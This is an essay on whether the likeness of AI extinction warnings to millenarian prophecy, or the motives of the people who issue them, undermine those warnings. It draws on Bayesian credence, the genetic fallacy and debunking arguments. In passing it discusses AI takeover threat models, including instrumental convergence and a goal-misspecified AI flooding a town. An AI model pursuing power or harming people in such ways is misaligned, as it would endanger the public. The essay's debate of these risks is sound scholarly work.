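# Whether apocalyptic resemblance or psychological origin discredits a risk argument

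## What the two objections say and what is needed to judge them

The ordinary way to test a warning of catastrophe is to examine the evidence and reasoning behind it. Many people who reject such warnings instead object that they resemble the failed doomsday prophecies of earlier centuries, or that fear, vanity, money or inherited religion led people to believe them. The philosophical question is whether either objection gives a good reason to doubt a warning, and if so, how much.

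The question arises for warnings of every kind, from nuclear winter to overpopulation. In September 2026 it arose in a public dispute over artificial intelligence (AI). According to Philip Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the dispute began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, backed him and put the probability that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent. President Trump called such fears a hoax, according to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, told Fox News that the belief was "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s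 Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) reported his remark with approval.

Sankar's phrase runs two objections together. They have different premises, and a critic needs different evidence to support each of them.

### The objection from resemblance

Set out in steps, the objection from resemblance goes like this:

1. The warning about AI has the marks of millenarian prophecy.
2. Millenarian prophecies have failed.
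3. A claim with the marks of a class of failed claims will fail too.
4. Therefore the warning about AI will fail.

Millenarianism is the belief that a sudden and total transformation of the world is near, usually ending in a perfected age. Scholars of religion define it slightly differently. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) cites the historian Frederic Baumgartner, who defines "millennialism" as the belief in a coming fundamental transformation of society that will change everything. It also cites the *Oxford Handbook of New Religious Movements*, where "millenarianism" usually means the violent version, in which cataclysm comes before utopia, and "millennialism" a more peaceful arrival.

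The best-known statement of premise 1 is in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that the AI risk movement has "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". He supports this with a definition of millenarianism copied from Wikipedia, into which he inserted the AI equivalents in square brackets. Some of the insertions fit easily, such as the arrival of AI as the coming transformation of society. Others fit less well. Where the definition says the disaster will be followed by "a new, purified world", Andreessen inserted "AI bans", but a world that has only banned a technology is a poor match for a purified one.

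Thelot makes the comparison in more detail, finding six stages in most millenarian stories: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue by a higher power, and utopia. He finds all six in talk about AI, with mass unemployment as the tribulation and the researcher who makes AI share human values as the rescuer. His list takes the utopia from the optimists and the mortal danger from the pessimists, so it fits someone who expects either utopia or ruin better than someone who expects only ruin. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) draws the same distinction from history, contrasting Christian millenarians, who expected Christ to turn society into a permanent utopia, with modern predictions of technological apocalypse, in which technology destroys society. Whether premise 1 is true therefore depends on which claim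 about AI a critic means.

Andreessen never supplies premises 2 and 3, but Ryan Briggs does in *The AI messiah* (2022), a post on the discussion forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good. Briggs imagines a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years and perhaps in 20, and that people who prepare will have heaven on earth while people who do not will die or suffer worse. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety research have this form. Humanity has heard many such claims and every one has been wrong, so he gives new ones almost no weight. He adds that surveys of experts inside the movement would hardly move him, since deferring to the believers of earlier prophecies would also have led people astray. Briggs makes the objection carefully. He concludes only that the probability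 is very low, which is the most premise 3 can support when stated as a likelihood, and he grants that other people may compare AI with different cases or have detailed arguments that persuade them.

Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different cases. Its editors write that they would worry about Coxon's warning "if we hadn't heard countless predictions" from experts before, and they cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in 1970 and President Carter's warning about oil in 1977. Both were secular forecasts by people who appealed to data. Briggs and the editors are therefore comparing the AI warning with two different sets of past claims, which may not have the same track record. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* goes through a similar list of expected disasters and treats the popularity of such predictions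 as a puzzle about society, but it allows that each prediction has its own reasoning and deserves separate evaluation.

### The objection from origin

The other objection concerns causes:

1. People believe the warning because of fear, self-importance, money or religious habit.
2. Those causes would produce the belief whether or not the danger was real.
3. A belief that people would hold whether or not it was true is unfounded.
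4. Therefore belief in the warning is unfounded.

Thelot writes that the similarities between AI warnings and older prophecies make the warnings less of a concern for policy and "more interesting as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". He moves from a likeness between stories to a claim about the minds of the people who tell them. That claim needs its own evidence, because two stories can be alike without having the same cause.

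Andreessen suggests several causes for the fear of AI. He thinks the people who build AI and also fear it may be moved by self-importance, and quotes a remark he attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." For professional safety researchers he suggests money ("They are paid to be doomers"), and for the rest, the cult. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* quotes the investor Steve Eisman, who thinks the AI companies are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", which would protect them from competitors. Sankar's explanation is religious. The Blaze's *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026) quotes a 2025 interview in which he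 said that secular people in Silicon Valley were "filling the God-shaped hole in their heart with AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a human in all areas.

These explanations cannot be combined into one stronger explanation, because Eisman describes executives who do not believe what they are saying, Sankar describes secularists who believe it with religious fervour, and no single person can do both. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly hold the fear, and that warnings that lead politicians to propose pauses are bad marketing for companies that need to grow. It also says that individuals who speak out have a motive, since they can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. So premise 1 needs checking person by person, or at least group by group,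 because showing that a chief executive would profit from regulation shows nothing about an employee who has just given up his salary.

Andreessen concedes that identifying the actors and impugning their motives is not enough. He also argues directly that AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and so has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complains that shouting about cults does not answer whether it will. Jacobs is right about the cult passage but less fair to the essay as a whole, because the argument about goals is an answer, whether or not it is a good one. A reader who wants to know if Andreessen is right would do best to examine that argument.

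### Credence and Bayes' rule

Judging how much either objection should matter requires a way of measuring belief. A *credence* is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 1; Hubinger's credence in human extinction from AI within ten years is above 0.1. A *reference class* is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new case, and the *base rate* is the share of claims in that class that turned out true. Briggs starts from a reference class of announcements that a godlike being is coming, with a base rate of zero so far.

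Evidence then moves the credence up or down. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A credence of 0.2 is the same as odds of 20 to 80, the chance that the claim is true set against the chance that it is false. Bayes' rule, in odds form, is:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises credence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

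Suppose a fire alarm goes off in a block of flats where 2 in every 100 alarms have meant a real fire. A tenant who knows only this should have a credence of 0.02 that the building is on fire, or odds of 2 to 98. She then sees smoke from under the laundry-room door. If such smoke appears in 80 per cent of real fires and 4 per cent of false alarms, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.04 = 20. Her odds become 40 to 98, and her credence rises to 40/138, or about 0.29.

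Now a neighbour, who cannot see the laundry room, shouts "Fire!" The tenant believes that he shouts in 90 per cent of real fires and only 5 per cent of false alarms. His shout therefore has a ratio of 18, which raises the odds to 720 to 98 and her credence to about 0.88. The caretaker then tells her that the neighbour is nervous and shouts in 60 per cent of false alarms. The ratio for his shout falls to 1.5, the odds fall to 60 to 98, and her credence falls to about 0.38.

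The caretaker's news is an objection from origin. It removed more than half of the tenant's credence, but it could not lower it below 0.29, her credence before the neighbour shouted, because his nerves are a reason to ignore him and not evidence that the laundry room is safe. For the shout to lower her credence below 0.29, the caretaker would have to show that the neighbour shouts *less* often when there is a fire than when there is none.

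The objection from resemblance affects a different part of the calculation, the starting odds, which were 2 in 100 for the tenant. A poor record can make the starting odds very low, but evidence can still raise them, as the smoke did when it multiplied the tenant's odds by 20. Doing the calculation for AI requires separate answers to how low the record of doomsday predictions should set the starting odds and whether the arguments about AI are more like the smoke or more like another shout.

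### Three conclusions an objector may want

An objector may want to establish that the claim is false, that the person who believes it is unjustified, or that a listener should lower their credence in it. One of these can be true without the others. The nervous neighbour's belief that there is a fire is unjustified, but there may still be a fire. A tenant who has seen smoke is justified in suspecting a fire even if the smoke turns out to be steam from a broken dryer. And someone who never believed the neighbour has no reason to lower their credence on learning about his nerves, even though his belief is unjustified.

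The public argument of September 2026 moves between the three conclusions without distinguishing them. When Eisman says the warnings are "all nonsense" because the companies want regulation, he uses a motive as a reason for calling a claim about AI false. Rejecting a claim solely because of its origin, when the origin has no bearing on its truth, is called the genetic fallacy. Sankar said in his Fox interview that the prophecies have "no rooting in a technical reality", meaning that the believers lack grounds. He also advised listeners that Americans "should not take this at face value". That advice could be sound even if he were wrong about the grounds, since most listeners cannot check them. Ball's complaint is also about listeners, in this case journalists who reported what Coxon and Hubinger said and hardly questioned where it came from, assuming that the people who make a technology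 know best what it will do. *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* keeps the conclusions separate by saying that a whistleblower's career incentives count but do not invalidate the warning.

The modest conclusion, that a listener should lower their credence, is the easiest for an objector to establish. It is less useful than it may seem because it doesn't specify how much to lower it. That depends on how much of the listener's credence rested on trust in the people giving the warning. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous only because Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about the risk, says so should lower their credence a lot if an attack on expert motives succeeds. Someone who has worked through the technical arguments has less reason to.

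Thelot and Andreessen also draw practical conclusions. Thelot thinks the warnings should matter less in making policy, and Andreessen thinks the "extreme beliefs" of a cult should not shape law. Neither conclusion follows from a low credence alone. The tenant who thinks there is a 2 in 100 chance that the alarm is right may still do well to walk downstairs, because the walk takes little effort and a fire could do great harm. A more burdensome precaution against the same small chance would be harder to defend. Judging the policy conclusions therefore requires estimates of the stakes and of the burden of precautions, in addition to a credence.

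### The order of work

Judging either objection starts with identifying which one is being made. Someone who says "It's a doomsday cult" may mean that the prediction belongs to a class with a bad record, or that its believers came to it through a process unrelated to whether it is true. Often the speaker has not decided which. It also helps to establish at this stage which of the three conclusions the speaker wants to draw.

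Judging an objection about origin requires evidence that fear or money produced the belief in these particular people. It also requires asking whether the same cause would have produced the belief if the danger were unreal. Sceptics have fears and incomes too, and a motive that counts against one side must also count against the other wherever it is present.

Judging the objection from resemblance requires a base rate for how often similar warnings have come true. To work one out, someone has to choose a reference class, give a reason for the choice, and count both the warnings that came true and those that did not. The next step is to assess the argument's premises and the evidence for them, along with Andreessen's claim that a program cannot have goals and any reply from the people who give the warning.

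The last step is to combine the results without counting any fact twice. Double counting is an easy mistake because the two objections often rely on the same fact. In the block of flats, burnt toast sets off most of the false alarms. This explains why the record is 2 in 100, but it gives the tenant no reason to lower her credence further, because the record already includes the alarms set off by toast. Similarly, if so many past prophecies failed because they came from fear and religious habit, a critic who starts from the low base rate of those prophecies has already allowed for those motives in the AI warning. The critic should lower the estimate again only if those motives are stronger among people who worry about AI than they were among the prophets.

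## Telling the genetic fallacy from relevant facts about a belief's origin

Logic teachers often use a story about the chemist August Kekulé to show that a belief's origin is irrelevant to whether it is true. While trying to work out the structure of benzene, Kekulé dreamt of a snake swallowing its own tail and came to believe that the molecule is a ring. He later confirmed the idea by experiment. Objecting that the idea came from a dream would miss the point, because Kekulé offered the experiments as evidence, not the dream. Philosophers describe this mistake as confusing the context of discovery (how someone came to think of a claim) with the context of justification (the grounds for accepting it).

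C. S. Lewis named a common version of this mistake in his 1940s essay "Bulverism". He invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man. Bulver learned from this that he could skip refuting people, assume they were wrong, and explain how they came to be so silly. Lewis thought that a critic has to show *that* someone is wrong before explaining *why*. If a man has done his accounts and believes that he has a large bank balance, others can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking his sums, not by studying his psychology. Sankar's remark about the God-shaped hole is Bulverism if he offers it instead of a reason to think the fears are groundless.

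Lewis's example works because the accounts can be checked. A friend who has only the man's word for the balance has good reason to ask whether he tends to exaggerate.

### Marbles and fuel gauges

McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, goes further and writes that "there's no such thing as a genetic fallacy". Kekulé's case shows only that a belief's origin sometimes doesn't bear on its truth, but the textbook rule is that it never does. McBrayer's counterexample is an urn in which 90 per cent of the marbles are white and 10 per cent black. Someone who draws a marble without looking and then learns what the urn contains has good reason, based on where the marble came from, to think it is white. Likewise, there is good reason to think a belief is true if it comes from a process that has produced nine true beliefs in ten.

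This dispute is partly about the definition of the fallacy. If committing it means relying on facts about a belief's origin that have no bearing on whether the belief is true, then people do commit it. But McBrayer is right that a critic does not commit it merely by mentioning a belief's origin.

Learning about a belief's origin can strengthen the case for the belief, remove its support, or count against it, depending on the source. McBrayer imagines a driver who believes her tank is full because the gauge reads full, and a friend who inspects the car. If he finds that the gauge is accurate, she has more reason for her belief than before. If he finds a severed wire between the tank and the gauge, so that the needle moves freely, she has an *undercutting defeater*, which is information that removes the support a reason gave without showing the claim is false. If he finds that the factory fitted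 the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads full when the tank is empty, she also has a *rebutting defeater*, which is information that counts directly against the claim, and she should think the tank is empty.

McBrayer says that the driver with the severed wire should suspend judgement. That is right if she had only the gauge to go on. Undercutting the gauge reading leaves her with whatever reasons she had before she looked at it. If she filled the tank an hour ago, she should still think it nearly full, and if she cannot remember when she last bought petrol, she should worry that it is low.

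The driver relied on the gauge as evidence, but Kekulé did not rely on his dream that way, so learning that dreams are no guide to chemistry would not weaken his case. Learning that dreams about molecules are usually wrong would give him some reason to doubt the benzene ring, but his experiments would far outweigh it, just as seeing a black marble in one's hand outweighs anything one knew about the urn it came from.

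McBrayer treats a source of mostly false beliefs as evidence against whatever it produces. This is a mistake when the claim concerns a rare event. In the block of flats, only 2 alarms in 100 meant a fire, but a tenant should still think a fire more likely when the alarm is ringing than when it is silent. A critic who has shown only that a source is usually wrong has not yet given a rebutting defeater. To do that, the critic would have to show that a claim becomes less likely when the source produces it.

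### The form of a debunking argument

A *debunking argument* concludes that a belief loses its justification because of how it came about. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out its form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011):

1. Causal premise: process X explains why a person believes that p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
3. Therefore the person's belief that p is unjustified.

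An *off-track process* is a way of forming beliefs that does not respond to whether they are true. Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) gives the best-known example, a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. A woman who discovers that someone slipped her this pill should lose confidence in the belief, even though Napoleon did lose. Joyce argues that moral beliefs are in a similar position if natural selection gave people those beliefs because they encouraged cooperation, not because they were true.

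Kahane's conclusion does not follow if the believer has other grounds for the belief. McBrayer imagines giving the pill to a historian who has studied the Napoleonic wars and toured the battlefield. Learning about the pill should hardly trouble her, because she has plenty of other evidence. Someone with no such evidence should become unsure, but can resolve the doubt by looking up the battle.

That second verdict is hard to reconcile with McBrayer's claim that an off-track origin has no effect when it lies outside a person's evidence. The simplest repair is to include the feeling of remembering that Napoleon lost in the person's evidence. The pill produced that feeling, so learning about the pill removes the support the feeling appeared to give.

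The epistemic premise is hard to establish because a process's reliability depends on how broadly the critic describes it. Some cognitive scientists trace belief in gods to a tendency to detect other agents on slight evidence, such as a rustle in the bushes. McBrayer notes that this tendency is usually right about other human beings but has a terrible record if one counts only fairies, goblins, trolls and the like. Philosophers have no agreed way of choosing how broadly to describe the process, a difficulty they call the generality problem. A critic who traces a warning to fear faces the same problem, because fear of deep water is a much better guide to danger than fear of the number thirteen.

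The critic also has to debunk evidence that people rely on. McBrayer discusses Joseph Bulbulia's argument that belief in gods would be widespread whether or not gods existed. If Bulbulia is right, religion's popularity is no evidence that it is true, but hardly any believers cite its popularity as evidence.

Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), distinguishes two ways a belief's origin can leave it unjustified. A *blocking* debunker prevents the belief from being justified, whether or not the believer knows about it. An *undermining* debunker removes justification the believer had until learning of it. If the man with the bank balance never did his accounts and believes in the money only because he wants it, his wish blocks his justification. The driver was justified in trusting her gauge until her friend told her about the wire. The same fact can block one person's justification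 and undermine another's, as when the man's wife loses hers on finding out that he never did the accounts.

### How much credence a debunking argument removes

Suppose a family lives below a dam of a type that has proved unsafe in 5 per cent of cases. An engineer who has inspected it believes that it is unsafe. If engineers of her standing believe this of 80 per cent of unsafe dams and 8 per cent of safe ones, her belief has a likelihood ratio of 10. The family's odds that the dam is unsafe rise from 5:95 to 50:95, and their credence from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent.

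A colleague of hers then shows the family her inspection records. She has condemned every dam she ever inspected, including many sound ones, and would have condemned this one whether or not it was safe. Her belief now has a ratio of 1, so the family's credence returns to 5 per cent, not to zero. It would fall below 5 per cent only if she condemned safe dams more readily than unsafe ones. If she did so twice as readily, the ratio would be 0.5 and the family's credence about 2.6 per cent.

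Often the listener is unsure whether the story about the expert is true. Suppose the family thinks, before hearing her verdict on their own dam, that there is an even chance she condemns every dam. The chance that she condemns an unsafe dam is then 90 per cent (the average of 80 and 100), and the chance that she condemns a safe one is 54 per cent (the average of 8 and 100). The ratio is about 1.7, so after a bad verdict the family's credence that their dam is unsafe is 8 per cent. Even though the story is as likely to be false as true, it removes most of the weight of her opinion, because an indiscriminate engineer condemns so many more safe dams than a careful one.

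McBrayer's example closer to prophecy is a charlatan who has announced the end of the world every year for many years. He would have made this year's announcement whatever was going to happen, so it also has a ratio of 1. His record removes a reason to take the date seriously, but it doesn't refute the prediction. The prediction is hard to believe because the chance of the world ending on any given date was tiny before he spoke. If a prophet predicted rain in Manchester regardless of the weather, his listeners would still expect rain, because it is common there.

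### What makes an origin damaging

Nearly every belief has an accidental history. Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, points out that she would not believe that Paris is the capital of France if she did not exist or if nobody had taught her so. Neither fact gives her any reason to doubt that belief. Anyone who wants to discredit a belief by its origin therefore needs a principle that separates damaging origins from harmless ones without discrediting every belief.

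*Modalist* accounts base the principle on whether the belief would track the truth in other possible situations. One version uses *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. Srinivasan explains why many philosophers reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. She would still believe that she is not a handless brain in a vat even if she were one. If knowledge required sensitivity, she would not know this, and on a widely held principle about inference she would not know that she has hands either.

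Another version appeals to *safety*, where a belief is safe if the person could not easily have been mistaken. Korman and Locke (2021) test this in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* with the case of Fred, who believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he remembers a mathematician telling him that someone had proved it. He then learns that his informant was one of Fermat's descendants, who know no mathematics and spread the news of a proof to profit from the family name. They had targeted Fred in particular, and they never fail to convince their targets. Fred should give up the belief, but a lack of safety cannot be the reason, because the belief still looks safe from his point of view. A mathematical truth could not easily have been false, and Fred could not easily have avoided being convinced by the descendants.

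Korman and Locke think a belief's origin undermines the belief when the believer learns that it has no suitable explanatory connection with the facts. For example, Nysha reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, then discovers that the author had no direct or indirect contact with the country and made everything up, so even if there are monarchs there, they had no influence on what he wrote.

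A belief can be reasonable even if the fact it concerns does not explain it. Tomorrow's sunrise does not explain why people expect it today, but they are right to expect it. Korman and Locke settle on the principle that a belief is defeated if the believer is not entitled to think that the facts they treat as reasons support it, given everything else they ought to accept. Past sunrises support the belief in tomorrow's. Nysha's reason was that the book said so, and once she knows that the author was making things up, what the book said no longer supports any belief about butterflies. Korman and Locke acknowledge that applying their principle depends largely on determining what supports what, and they think it should.

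They had previously defended a looser principle, which required only an explanatory connection between the belief and facts from the same subject area. *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* shows the problem with this principle through the example of a man who seems to remember eating a durian for breakfast, then learns that he has taken a drug that causes false memories of unusual fruit. His belief is about both durians and himself, and the fact that he took the drug is also about him. Whether the looser principle requires him to give up the belief therefore depends on which subject area one picks. The paper considers the later principle an improvement, but not a satisfying explanation of why defeat occurs when it does.

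A disaster that has not happened cannot have caused anyone to believe in it, so the complaint that believers are not responding to the disaster itself applies to every forecast, including the good ones. Asking whether they would still believe if the forecast were false is just as unhelpful, since a person who is sure of tomorrow's sunrise would be equally sure if something unseen were going to prevent it. A forecaster can, however, respond to the present condition of a dam, a virus or the financial system. It is more useful to ask whether beliefs like the forecaster's are more common where that condition is dangerous than where it is not.

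A psychological explanation of a belief can also be correct but leave out what caused the psychological state. Srinivasan considers a sceptic who explains her belief that there is a computer in front of her by the state of her brain. This explanation leaves out the computer, which may well have caused the brain state. In the same way, fear may explain why someone believes a warning, and a real danger may explain the fear.

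### Whether origins add anything to disagreement

Some appeals to origin may be disguised appeals to disagreement. White discusses an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford in the 1960s and came to accept the distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone and truths that depend on how the world is. People who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, and Cohen suspected that he would have too if he had gone there. White questions whether the story about graduate schools adds anything, since Cohen already knew that equally able philosophers, familiar with the same arguments, disagreed with him. Their disagreement may have been a reason to be less confident even before he considered his own education, but if it wasn't, it is hard to see why his choice of university would be.

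White's point is persuasive for someone in Cohen's position, who can assess the arguments on both sides. It is less persuasive for an outsider who can only count how many experts hold each view. Suppose a second engineer also condemns the family's dam, and both engineers are careful. If they reached their verdicts independently, the likelihood ratios multiply to 100 and the family's credence rises to about 84 per cent. If the second was a pupil of the first and always repeats her verdicts, the family's credence should stay at 34 per cent. The origin of the second opinion therefore makes a large difference even though the engineers agree.

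Coliva (2025), in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge*, agrees with White that tracing a belief to upbringing does not in itself undermine it. She begins with John Stuart Mill's remark that the causes which make a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. But most people who believe Pythagoras's theorem, or that smoking causes cancer, were also taught to believe it and could not produce the proof or the medical evidence. Coliva argues that their beliefs are rational because the proof and the evidence exist and they are deferring to people who have them. The fact that others disagree does not help the debunker either, since some groups deny that anyone has been to the Moon and this gives nobody else a reason to doubt it.

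Coliva thinks the charge succeeds only in "deep disagreement", where each side's reasons either assume what is in dispute or are no stronger than the other side's, and further evidence could not settle it. Her example is the existence of God. A believer who cites the Bible as God's revealed word has assumed that God exists, and an atheist who accepts only scientific causes has assumed something the believer rejects. Anyone on either side who realises that they hold their view because of their upbringing loses the support they thought their reasons gave. Coliva does not think agnosticism is an easy alternative, because suspending judgement is rational when one knows what sort of evidence is missing, as with an unproved theorem, and nobody can say what would settle whether God exists.

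In Katia Vavova's plainer account, which Coliva discusses, the trouble comes from learning that one's belief was formed unreliably. One example is priming, in which an earlier cue nudges a person towards a belief without their noticing. Coliva replies that anyone should revise a belief on learning this, whatever the cause, so it cannot be what is special about upbringing. Coliva may be right, but critics of a catastrophe warning usually allege that the belief was formed unreliably, as Vavova describes. Most quarrels about catastrophe are not deep in Coliva's sense, because both sides accept measurements and experiments as evidence even when they disagree about how much these prove.

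Srinivasan cautions critics who want to debunk many beliefs at once. Every debunking argument depends on a philosophical premise about what justification requires, and people's views on that question also vary with their culture and training. A critic who holds that such influences make philosophical judgements worthless is not entitled, by his own standards, to that premise. Srinivasan concludes that the critic may be right but cannot offer anyone a reason to agree with him.

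### A test for appeals to origin

Suppose the engineer gave her verdict and also told the family that the spillway, the channel that carries floodwater past the dam, can take only half the flow of the worst flood on record. They can compare the spillway's dimensions with the river authority's figures, or pay another surveyor to do it. If she is right, and if a shortfall of that size is ten times as common in unsafe dams as in safe ones, their credence goes back up to 34 per cent. Her records make no difference this time, because the family can confirm the shortfall without relying on her. This holds even if she looked for it only because she condemns every dam she sees.

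If she had told them only that the dam looked wrong to her, they would have had nothing to check, and her records would have been a good reason to disregard the remark. Debunking gives people reason to discount someone's word or intuition, but not a premise that others can verify. Andreessen's remark that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" could therefore be a reason to give less weight to a researcher's bare opinion, if the pay does shape that opinion, but it doesn't rebut an argument the researcher has published.

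A listener can test an appeal to origin with four questions:

1. Is the listener relying on someone's word or intuition, or on something that the listener or an independent person can check? If it can be checked, the objector has to address it directly.
2. Did the cause that the critic names produce the thing the listener is relying on, or something else that nobody cites?
3. How much more often would that cause lead to the belief if the claim were true than if it were false? Only if there is no difference has the critic removed all the weight of the testimony.
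4. Does the critic ask the listener to go back to the credence they would have had without the testimony, or to go lower? Going lower requires evidence that the source is wrong more often than chance would explain, as with the reversed gauge, or separate evidence against the claim.

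## Checking whether a psychological or religious explanation is true and one-sided

A debunking argument fails if its causal story is false, however damaging the story would be if true. The philosopher Maarten Boudry illustrates this with Sigmund Freud's account of religion. Freud thought a "primal horde" of sons had once killed their father, their descendants inherited the guilt, and people came to worship a projection of the dead man. Boudry agrees with Freud that such an origin would undermine belief in God, since people could feel repressed guilt whether or not God exists. But few scientists take the story seriously, so believers need not worry about it.

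Critics have offered at least six causal stories about people who expect a catastrophe from AI. To take away most of the weight of those people's word, a story has to meet three conditions:

1. There is evidence for it, beyond the fact that it would explain the belief.
2. It covers the people whose judgement the listener relies on.
3. The cause it names would have produced the belief whether or not the risk was real.

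### Projected dominance and projected capitalism

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI are picturing a ruthless man. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes his remark that "AI dystopias project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal and does not supply the goal. Humans want to dominate their rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped their brains. He thinks people who expect an intelligent machine to want the same are mistaking a human trait for a property of intelligence.

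Pinker combines an argument about machines with a diagnosis of people, and his evidence supports only the argument. He reports no finding about what worried people have in mind, or whether domineering people worry more. The diagnosis also covers only those who expect AI to crave power. Pinker himself describes a newer fear that involves no craving, in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because its goal does not mention the town. He answers this fear directly, arguing that nobody could be clever enough to build such a machine and foolish enough to give it control without testing it. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* object that he has missed the reason for the worry, which they call instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources would help a system achieve almost any goal.

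In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang describes a different projection. He argues that billionaires such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because that was their own attitude. Musk's example is an AI that is set to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says technology start-ups behave the same way, trying to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors while treating the damage as somebody else's problem. He cites Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things", and Uber's practice of steering drivers with bad credit into car loans.

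Chiang's evidence is the likeness between the imagined AI and the companies. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replies that such likenesses are too easy to find. He invents one for black holes, which are real. In his example, Einstein imagined stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists like him helped science departments suck up money that should have gone to the humanities. Alexander adds that when a patient thinks her husband hates their children, amateur therapists often tell her that the hatred is really her own, and are then shocked to learn that he has been abusing the children.

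He also objects that Chiang attributes the theory to the wrong people. He says it came from Nick Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. He adds that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. Chiang could still be right about Musk, but that would matter only to a listener who was relying on Musk.

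Chiang's explanation has more trouble meeting the third condition. He believes that corporations pursue a single measure of success at the expense of everything else, even though the people inside them know better. If so, someone who has run one has seen a powerful system pursue a goal that nobody would endorse on reflection, and that experience could be relevant to AI. The fear would be off-track only if nothing about corporations carried over to machines. Chiang's main reason for thinking nothing does is that superintelligence is a vague idea that people could picture in almost any form.

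### Fear of the future, escape and money

The economist Robin Hanson gives a more general explanation in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, an April 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. After four decades among futurists and their audiences, he has noticed that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, and then become deeply uncomfortable. They usually recover by telling themselves that it is all science fiction, which he thinks ChatGPT made harder to do.

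Hanson supports this by comparing AIs with our descendants. Human cultures change at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, with or without AI, and that anyone who fears AI because its values may be alien should fear those descendants too. When Hanson put this to people online, most said they worried far more about AI but could not explain much about why. He suggests in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023) that the reason is partly prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly fear of change, and that not knowing what future AIs will be like makes this fear worse.

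Hanson's account is easier to test than either projection story because it predicts that people who fear AI will also be uneasy about other radical technologies. One reader replied that he, his friends and Yudkowsky welcome new technology in general but not superhuman AI. If that is typical of the people who developed the argument, Hanson's account doesn't explain their fear, though it may be right about the wider public, whose support for regulation he wants to explain. A survey could settle this, but Hanson has only his own experience and the replies he received. His comparison also works best if the two futures are about equally dangerous, and he concedes that a single AI that suddenly took over would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans.

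In *The Rage of the AI Guy* (2025), Freddie deBoer attributes AI "maximalism", which includes predictions of both utopia and extermination, to a broad dissatisfaction with modern life and the natural tendency to assume that one's own time is the most important. He thinks it comes from a hunger for deliverance from the "terrible mundane burdens" of ordinary life. His evidence is mostly tone. He describes bitter AI enthusiasts on Reddit, and a careful article on embryo screening in which Alexander suddenly asks whether anyone will still be growing old in 2070.

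Tone is a poor guide to motive. In the same essay, deBoer guessed that the political scientist Yascha Mounk was defensive about AI because Mounk used it to do most of his writing. Mounk objected strongly, and deBoer added a note saying that he believed him. DeBoer's explanation also fits people who are hopeful about AI better than people who fear it. Someone who longs for rescue from ordinary life has an obvious reason to believe in a machine that ends ageing, but much less reason to believe in one that kills everyone.

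Eisman's claim that companies want regulation is one of several versions of the commercial explanation. Contributors to The Immanent Frame, a website about religion and secularism, write that talk of a half-controllable "robot God" diverts attention from the growing power of corporations. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker points out that rich technologists have paid for institutes that look for new existential threats.

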